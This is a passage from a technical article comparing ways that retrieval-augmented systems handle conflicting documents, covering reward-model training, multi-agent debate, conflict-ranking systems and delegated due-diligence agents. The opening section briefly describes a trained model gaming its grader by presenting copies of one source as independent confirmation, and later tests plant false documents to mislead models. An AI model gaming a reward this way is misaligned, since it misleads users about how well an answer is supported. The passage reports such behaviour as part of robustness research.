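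Zhao and colleagues designed a test for this problem, using questions where all the support in the documents comes from one origin. An honest answer to these questions can't earn a label above 3, because it has no second independent source to cite. A higher label means that the judge made a mistake or that the model presented copies of one source as independent confirmation. The paper gives no results for this test, so the size of the problem is unknown.

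Using a different model for the final scores offers some protection, since an answer that exploits a quirk of the small reward model may not get a high score from Gemini. But Gemini applied the same six checks, so a weakness in the checks could distort both models' scores. A reward model can also learn superficial cues from its training data. In an early version of the data, about 81% of the examples of badly weighed evidence used emphatic wording. A model trained on them could have learned to give lower scores to answers with a confident tone, so the researchers rewrote the examples in neutral language.

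The reward also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A false answer can score well if it faithfully reports two bad sources, and Zhao and colleagues claim only that grounding improved. Anyone who trains this way should compare answer recall before and after training and run the single-origin test on both versions of the model. If labels above 3 become more common on those questions after training, that is a reason to stop and read the answers.

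### Agents that each read one document

A builder who can't retrain a model can still change how it reads the documents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, proposed a system called MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of one model debate:

1. Each copy, or agent, reads one document and answers the question from it alone.
2. An aggregator, also a language model, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
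3. Each agent sees the combined answer and keeps or revises its own.
4. The aggregator combines the answers again. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

A model that reads each document separately is less likely to miss an answer that appears in only one of them. In the paper's example, several documents give the birth year of the basketball player Michael Jordan, while only one gives that of the professor Michael I. Jordan. A model that reads all the documents together may leave out the professor's birth year.

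The team also built RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes several problems in each question. It extends AmbigDocs, the collection of questions about shared names. Each of the 500 RAMDocs questions has one to three right answers, with one to three documents supporting each answer. For each question, the researchers also included up to two documents with a planted wrong answer and up to two irrelevant or poor ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

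The table compares debate with putting all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval, the third dataset, has one right answer per question and some documents that contradict it. All figures are percentages of correct responses.

| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, debate | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 27.3 | 43.1 |
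| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 26.4 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 38.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 63.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

Debate helped most when a dataset had a single kind of problem. On RAMDocs, where the system has to keep some differing answers and reject others, debate raised scores by only 1.8 to 5.8 points. The models tested are from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with either method.

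False documents remained a serious weakness. In a test with two right answers, each backed by one document, the researchers added up to three documents that promoted the same wrong answer. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46%. Debate was more accurate however many false documents were added, but its accuracy also fell. Since every document gets its own agent, copies of a false page would presumably add agents arguing for the wrong answer, so a builder should remove the copies before the debate starts.

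The method also needs many model calls. Ten documents require 11 calls per round and up to 33 in all. One round may be enough, though. On FaithEval, Llama scored 27.3% with one prompt, 37.8% after one round and 43.1% after three, so the first round gave two thirds of the gain with a third of the maximum number of calls. None of these datasets tests whether debate produces a fair summary of opposing opinions.

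### Systems that detect and resolve each conflict

ConflictRAG, by Wang, Li and colleagues, finds conflicts with the pairwise check described earlier, then applies a different rule to each kind. For temporal conflicts it puts the latest source first, and for conflicts of opinion it presents every view with its source.

For factual conflicts it ranks the documents. A language model scores each one for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. A criterion matters more if it separates the documents well:

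weight = (1 − entropy of the criterion) ÷ (sum of 1 − entropy over all five criteria)

A criterion gets almost no weight when all the documents score about the same on it, because its entropy is then close to 1. This method chose the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a language model simply picked one.

ConflictRAG's accuracy was 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, a single prompt that told the model to find, classify and resolve conflicts. The judge favored annotated answers, and adjusting for this reduced the lead to 3.1 to 3.7 points.

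An experiment that removed one part of the system at a time supports the idea that different types of conflict need different rules. On 500 questions with conflicts mostly written by GPT-4o, the full system answered 71.4% correctly. Without the step that identifies the type of conflict, the system treated every conflict as factual, and its accuracy fell to 63.5%.

The system was least accurate on opinions, at 60.4% correct compared with 73.8% for factual conflicts. Because it had no category for complementary information, it could also mistake compatible answers, such as the names of the two biggest airports, for a factual conflict and discard one. The authority scores also come from a language model, so an official-sounding name could inflate them. Detection alone cost about $26 per thousand queries with five documents each, roughly seven times what Khatri and colleagues later paid to have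 Gemini 3.8 Flash classify whole pages of results.

*Seeing Through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Transparent Conflict Resolution, a method that deals mainly with conflicts between documents and a model's memory. It estimates how well a passage matches the question, whether the passage is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer unaided. It then passes these estimates to the model as learned input vectors. In the team's tests, this improved conflict detection and made misleading passages less likely to override a correct answer. But the estimates don't indicate whether two documents differ because of age, opinion or ambiguity, so the system needs another way to choose the form of the answer. The method also doesn't work with a hosted model that accepts only text.

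### Conflicts that disappear between agents

Larger research systems often have a lead agent that assigns documents to workers and writes the final report from their findings. A conflict can go unreported if two workers read different figures for the same quantity and neither sees the other's.

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers used 11 due-diligence tasks, in which agents review a collection of legal and business documents and report any warning signs. They created 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not in others, such as two revenue figures for the same company and year. The agents received no hint of the conflicts.

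GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did every task twice under three arrangements with similar budgets. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that remained at each stage.

| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Both figures reached the lead | Both figures in the report | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 50.2 | 50.2 | 18.3 | 16.2 |
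| Lead may use workers and read documents itself | 62.8 | 54.8 | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| Workers must read separate parts, and the lead can't read documents | 68.7 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 13.2 |

Systems required to delegate found the most evidence but flagged the fewest conflicts. The biggest loss came when workers reported to the lead. Workers had read both conflicting figures in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106. A worker has little reason to mention a figure that looks normal on its own.

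Compulsory delegation flagged more conflicts than a single agent when one worker had seen both figures (34.2% compared with 22.5% on the same cases), but fewer when the figures were split between workers (10.0% compared with 18.9%). The split still mattered when both figures reached the lead, which flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures but only 17.1% when they came from different workers. The 17.1% figure is based on just 35 cases.

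Optional delegation worked best for all three models, but only Claude Haiku 5.5 created workers in all 22 of its runs. Its detection rate rose from 15.8% to 30.1%. The GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs and got almost none of the paired figures from them, so delegation can't explain much of their smaller gains. The exact differences are uncertain because each model ran only 11 tasks, twice each.

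MADAM-RAG also splits documents between agents, but all its agents answer the same narrow question, so competing answers are likely to reach the aggregator. Due-diligence workers have to guess which of many figures will matter. It might help to have them return every key figure in a fixed table, with its date and source, so that a program can compare the entries. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any change to the reports.

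### What to try first

Nobody has compared all these methods on the same questions. A sensible order starts with the cheapest remedy for the failure that the builder has observed:

1. **Fix the input and the prompt.** Remove copies and misleading dates, then test a short instruction about conflicts. This costs little, and the later methods also work better with clean input.
2. **If the system uses several agents and conflicts go missing,** let the lead open the documents and give workers overlapping material. This needs no training and can stay within the same budget.
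3. **If valid answers with few supporting documents disappear,** have the model answer from each document separately and combine the results once. Add further rounds only if they improve the score on the system's own questions.
4. **If the model chooses the wrong source on factual questions,** add a step that ranks the sources by date and authority, and run it only on queries where a cheap classifier has found a conflict.
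5. **If the model answers when the documents don't contain an answer,** train it on a few hundred good answers and refusals. Pay for traces if it then declines too many questions it could have answered.
6. **If well-cited answers still rest on copies or weak evidence,** consider reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues needed five multi-chip servers and about 300,000 grading calls for one training run, and the result still missed conflicts about as often as before. A builder whose main problem is missed conflicts should therefore spend the money on one of the earlier steps.
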